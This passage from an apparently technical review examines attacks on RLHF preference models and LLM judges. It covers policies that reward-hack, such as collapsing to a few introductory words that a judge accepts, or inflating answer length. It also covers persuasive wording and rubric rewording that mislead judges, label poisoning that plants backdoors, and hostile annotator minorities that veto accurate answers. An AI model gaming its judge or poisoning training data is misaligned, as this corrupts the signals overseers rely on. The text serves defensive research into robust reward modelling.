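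The shared errors can also be ordinary. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy on an ensemble, and it doubled the length of its answers. A search for disagreement would have missed this exploit.

### Training on the attacks

Bukharin and colleagues turned their attacks into training data. They paired each attacking answer with an ordinary answer that scored above average, and labelled the ordinary one as preferred. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and trained a new preference model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

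The tests of this repair used models with 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the three in the table. Policies trained on the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on an ordinary one. In the test with a gold score, the highest score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a smaller decline after the peak. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed (84.0% compared with 83.3%). The full procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary training.

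Nobody checks the new labels by hand, so some may be wrong. For two of the three large models, people agreed in only about 80% of cases that the attack had succeeded. If the rate was similar for the smaller models, about a fifth of the new pairs may have penalised answers that were no worse than the alternative. This could partly explain why adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, though Bukharin and colleagues suspect it happened because the attacks were too similar.

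A model that resists one attack may still fail against another. Tamber and colleagues trained a preference model on several kinds of attack at once and then repeated their search:

| Type of edit | Success before training | Success after training | Average rounds before | Average rounds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled letters and words | 93% | 63% | 98 | 276 |
| Swaps guided by the model's own gradients | 95% | 65% | 94 | 272 |
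| Plausible word substitutions | 99% | 97% | 49 | 83 |

Plausible word substitutions, which the training didn't include, still worked almost every time. But they took more rounds, which matters because a policy in training can't search as thoroughly on each prompt as this program did. Gemini 3 Flash compared the finished policies and chose those trained on the hardened models 46% of the time and those trained on the ordinary model 39% to 43% of the time, with the rest ties. The gain is small but statistically significant, and the policies it chose more often also tended to drift less from the original.

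### Misleading the judge

Studies since 2025 have found that the prompted judges behind many compositional models are easy to mislead. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed the problem when training collapsed and the policy wrote only a few introductory words, which its judge accepted as correct solutions. On one dataset, two open models with about 70 billion parameters accepted empty replies 51% and 66% of the time on average. The rate was 10% for GPT-4o and about 1% for o1 and Claude 4. Adding 20,000 counterexamples to the training data of a much smaller judge brought its rate close to zero, but majority voting did not reliably help.

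Other attacks leave an answer's content intact. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), persuasive wording often raised the scores of flawed solutions, and every judge was vulnerable. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test of 12 judges in which changing the prompt template alone shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Developers who adjust a template to improve accuracy may therefore make the judge less robust without noticing.

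Harmlessness is the feature that matters most for jailbreaks, and judges are particularly unreliable on it. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared three prompted judges with human labels on 596 answers. Before any attack, the judges recognised 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. Surrounding the same harmful text with innocent framing reversed their verdicts 57% to 100% of the time. A classifier trained to detect harm recognised 97% of the harmful answers before any attack, although about a sixth of the answers it flagged were harmless. A compositional model with a strict veto on harm would do better to base the veto on such a classifier than on a general-purpose judge.

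Narrow criteria don't necessarily solve the problem. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses generated pairs of answers, one satisfying a criterion and the other violating it. A 7-billion-parameter judge changed its verdict in the right direction for only 38% of 493 pairs, and in the wrong direction for 18%. Stronger judges should do better, and *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) finds that, within a model family, policies tend to exploit weaker judges sooner.

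A compositional model is especially vulnerable when one judge scores all its features. Suppose ten features each have a weight of 0.1. A trick that adds a point to one feature raises the total by 0.1, but one that fools the judge on all ten raises it by 1. Taking the minimum score instead of the weighted sum doesn't help, because the lowest score rises with the others. Using different judges for different features would help if the judges had different weaknesses. So would using features that need no judge, such as whether a program runs.

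An attacker with access to the rubric can also change the criteria. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to reword a judge's rubric so that the judge stayed accurate on a benchmark but became less accurate on other comparisons. In the worst case, agreement with human labels on harmlessness rose from 69% to 71% on the benchmark and fell from 83% to 55% elsewhere. The largest fall for helpfulness was 9.5 points. The new rubrics didn't look suspicious, since people and language models tended to prefer them to the originals in blind comparisons.

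Policies trained on the altered judge's labels won 24% to 43% of comparisons with policies trained on the original judge's labels. A majority vote among three judges recovered at most 3.7 points of lost accuracy, and checking the rubric on a second benchmark recovered none of the 28-point loss. Ding and colleagues attribute the change to a shift in how the judge weighed its criteria. A compositional model with fixed numerical weights would limit this shift because rewording a criterion can't change its weight, though it could still change what the judge counts as meeting the criterion.

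### Poisoned labels

The theorems on strategic voting show that some annotators could gain by misreporting, and experiments suggest that a small share of false labels can be enough to manipulate a model. *SAFER* reviews one experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. In another, flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes flipping labels on a single topic, which makes the preference model score answers on that topic wrongly.

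These results seem to conflict with a theoretical analysis cited in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), which found that misleading a policy may take a large amount of added data. However, the attacks differ in their goals and in what the attacker can do. A backdoor changes behaviour on a few prompts that honest annotators may never have labelled, while changing a policy's general behaviour means outweighing many honest labels. Flipping existing labels also removes honest evidence, which adding new comparisons does not do.

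### A veto for a hostile minority

Distributional models are meant to preserve minority views, but the labels don't show whether a minority is sincere. Suppose honest annotators value an accurate answer about a company's safety record at 1, and everyone values an evasive answer at 0. A hostile group, perhaps paid by the company, labels as though the accurate answer were worth −4. If the group makes up 2% of annotators, the accurate answer has a mean of 0.90 and still ranks above the evasive one. But its 1% quantile is −4, so risk-averse scoring based on that quantile chooses the evasive answer.

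The size of the group needed to block the accurate answer depends on the ranking rule:

| Ranking rule | Hostile share needed |
|---|---|
| Mean | 20% |
| 10% quantile | 10% |
| Mean minus 0.4 standard deviations | 9% |
| 1% quantile of the true distribution | 1% |
| 1% quantile of a fitted normal distribution | 0.7% |

The normal distribution makes the veto slightly easier to obtain, because a few extreme scores affect its whole lower tail. The group could also concentrate on one topic. If 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons concern the company, 1% of the labels on that topic is only 10. A trained network would probably smooth over so few labels, so the group would likely need more.

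A model trained only on comparisons can learn a value of −4 only if the accurate answer sometimes loses to much worse ones. The hostile group therefore has less influence if it votes only on close comparisons. It has more if developers collect ratings, because annotators can then state extreme values directly.

Risk-averse scoring does make it harder for the same group to promote a bad answer. If honest annotators rate an answer −1 and the hostile group rates it 4, the group must make up more than 20% of annotators to raise the answer's mean score above the evasive answer's 0, and more than 99% to raise its 1% quantile above 0. Risk-averse scoring therefore protects well against attempts to make a policy give answers most people reject, but makes it easier to stop the policy from giving useful ones. A group that blocks every alternative can still get the answer it wants.

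Discarding extreme votes would remove the veto, but it would also silence people with good reason to object. If 2% of users have epilepsy and an answer recommends a flashing display, their scores could look like the hostile group's. Records of who made each comparison would help find annotators who vote together in suspicious ways, but developers would still have to decide which objections are legitimate.

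*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) learns a spread from comparisons and subtracts a measure of uncertainty from the reward during policy training. The spread widens both when labels conflict and when an answer is unfamiliar. Policies trained this way improved for longer than those trained on a Bradley–Terry model before getting worse. But the penalty would also lower the reward for any answer that a hostile group had made look contentious.

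### The missing attack on the redesigns

No published study appears to have run an adaptive attack on a distributional or compositional preference model, which is the main gap in the evidence about both designs. Bukharin and colleagues and Zhang, Huo and colleagues attacked models that output a single score, and the judge in Ding and colleagues' study gave one overall verdict instead of scoring features separately. Policies trained on rubrics do adapt to the judge, but only to the extent that ordinary training causes.

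There is little reason to expect the redesigns to be immune. Risk-averse scoring still reduces each answer to one number, which is all the gibberish attack requires. The attacker would have to find text with a high mean and a narrow spread, which is harder than finding a high mean alone. But training on disagreement doesn't teach the model to widen its spread on nonsense. ArmoRM and the diffusion model also build on networks from ordinary preference models, so they may inherit some of those networks' errors. Prompted judges would probably reject most of the gibberish that trained models score highly, but they have other weaknesses.

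A fair test would let the attacker optimise the exact score that the developer uses, such as the 1% quantile or the weighted sum after any veto. It would compare the result with that of the same number of attempts on an ordinary model built from the same network and data. People would have to judge at least a sample of the answers, since an attack that fools the preference model may fool an automated judge too.
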